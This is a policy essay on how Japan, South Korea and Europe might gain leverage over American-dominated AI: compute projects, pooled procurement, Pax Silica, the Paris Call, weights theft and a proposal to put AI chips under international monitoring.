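Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each chip did the work of ten H100s, the cluster would have about a sixth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Noetra does not need to match OpenAI because it aims to produce models for robots and factories, with one due around 2028 and another around 2030, but it still needs American chips.

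South Korea has done well with limited resources. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", which are large AI computing centres. It offers up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Together this would total about $35 billion over several years, a twentieth of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. The first centres will probably not open until mid-2028.

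A serious attempt to build a frontier model would cost far more. Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimated in June 2026 that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each Blackwell equals at least two H100s, the project would have about as much computing power as the five large American developers combined had at the end of 2025. The allies could afford this, but Leicht doubted that any government would pay its share of a speculative venture that the United States could obstruct by blocking the chips. The project would also need American coding agents at first, because without them its engineers would work much more slowly than their American competitors.

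Brookings proposes a more modest arrangement in which Europe, Japan and South Korea pool what requires scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls a system and may pay extra to avoid a Chinese supplier. Members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and major spending would need a supermajority, so no single country could dominate spending decisions or block them.

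Part of the money would come from public purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money available for the gigafactories. If governments committed some of that spending to the new systems in advance, companies could borrow against the contracts. Brookings compares this approach to the launch orders that got Airbus started and contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards without producing a competitor to the American firms. Brookings concedes that the whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions.

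Brookings also argues that the allies should not use their chokepoints to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers to let mutual dependence encourage restraint on both sides. This is sensible advice for protecting trade, but it would leave the allies with few ways to respond if the American government became the danger.

Others doubt that allies should try to build models at all. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that the race these countries can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. A Forethought newsletter post suggests making a cut-off expensive for American companies by hosting their data centres in return for guaranteed access, using their models widely and buying their shares. A lab with customers and data centres abroad would also find it easier to resist its own government,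 as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. But an American company would have to obey an order like June's wherever its servers were. The host government could seize the data centre, but it might get the chips without a usable model.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, thinks this kind of bargain suits the American companies. She objects less to the claim that Europe needs the latest models than to the suggestion that it should offer almost anything to get them, including energy and permitting incentives for the big cloud companies. She calls it dangerous to let frontier models into European factories on those terms. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that countries that align themselves with an AI superpower get the technology quickly and cheaply, but may have to accept the superpower's standards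 and values, and are exposed if its priorities change. An ally that adopted American AI throughout its government would become a more valuable customer, but its criticism would be less independent.

### What governments have agreed

Most democracies that control chokepoints in the AI supply chain have joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed the EU's joining, but the EU signed in late June 2026, within weeks of the order that cut off its access to Anthropic's models.

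Membership of Pax Silica may limit what allies can do separately. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, described by Brookings, which said that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of democracies building their own models. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

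Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. They promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

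The warnings could be useful, because allied governments might hear about a dangerous model from the company that built it. But the American government did not promise to let its companies send them. If officials classified an incident, OpenAI would have to choose between keeping its voluntary pledge to France and obeying American secrecy law.

Allies have been slower to combine their leverage than to sign declarations. The columnist Gideon Rachman wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse. Dependence also makes it harder for them to act together, since each can hope to get better terms by negotiating separately with Washington.

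### More labs to race and to rob

If the allies built frontier labs, they would add competitors to a race that many people already think is too fast. A European government that had spent hundreds of billions catching up would be reluctant to stop just as it caught up, and any pause would need one more government's agreement. Brookings's proposal largely avoids this by staying away from the frontier, but that would also give the allies less power over what happens there.

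There would also be more weights to steal. If each of four projects had an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%. The harm would depend on which project lost its weights. As long as downloadable models trail the frontier by only three months, a thief who stole the third-best model would gain very little. The same theft could be a disaster in Chokepoint World, which is also where allies would most want a lab of their own.

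A country that holds a chokepoint can slow the race without joining it, and unlike a country with a frontier lab, it has no model weights to guard. *The Awareness Gap* suggests that countries doing badly out of AI may want to slow it by restricting machines or regulating how companies use the technology. Their motive would be economic, but people worried about losing control of AI might welcome the result.

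### Equal states, unequal citizens

Even if the allies obtained AI as good as Washington's, neither their citizens nor Americans might be any freer. Every government could use the same models to replace the officials, soldiers and workers it now depends on. *Extreme power concentration* cites Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democracy as the result of bargaining between capitalists and workers. A Dutch veto over lithography machines would not give American workers any bargaining power.

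A 2026 proposal for mutual monitoring between states argues that governments with equally capable AI would still compete over how aggressively they used it. One that let AI run its factories, agencies and army without waiting for human approval would grow faster than one that kept people in charge, so democracies would face pressure to drop their safeguards. Several powers that check one another could therefore each become less accountable at home. The argument is weaker among close allies, who do not fear invasion by one another, but they would all still be competing with China.

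The proposed remedy would remove the pressure by putting most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few closely watched sites under an international organisation. The organisation would develop the most advanced AI there, approve what governments wanted to use it for, and monitor everything the systems did in the outside world. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off. The sites would be far from any city so that a state with the means could destroy them with missiles if the organisation became tyrannical. To get reluctant powers to join, France and Britain would announce in advance that they might act against anyone who developed AGI outside the system, first with trade restrictions and, in the extreme, with strikes on data centres.

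The proposal would give outsiders much more power to see and stop a government's use of AI than any chokepoint does. But it would also create the most powerful AI organisation in the world, which conflicts with its aim of preventing a concentration of power, and give that organisation a record of everything that governments and perhaps citizens did with AI. The threats are also a serious weakness, because France and Britain would be threatening a nuclear-armed ally on which both rely, and a misjudged warning could start the war it was meant to prevent. According to the proposal, early and deliberately vague warnings should make this less likely, but it is uncertain whether the approach would do more good than harm.

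The proposal might also fail to protect the people it is meant to help. Ending the race would remove one reason for a government to automate its police, but a president who wanted to find the organisers of protests would have another reason to do so. Other governments could cut him off, but they might be as slow to act as the EU was with Hungary. The proposal would also let governments take back more of the chips once the situation was stable.
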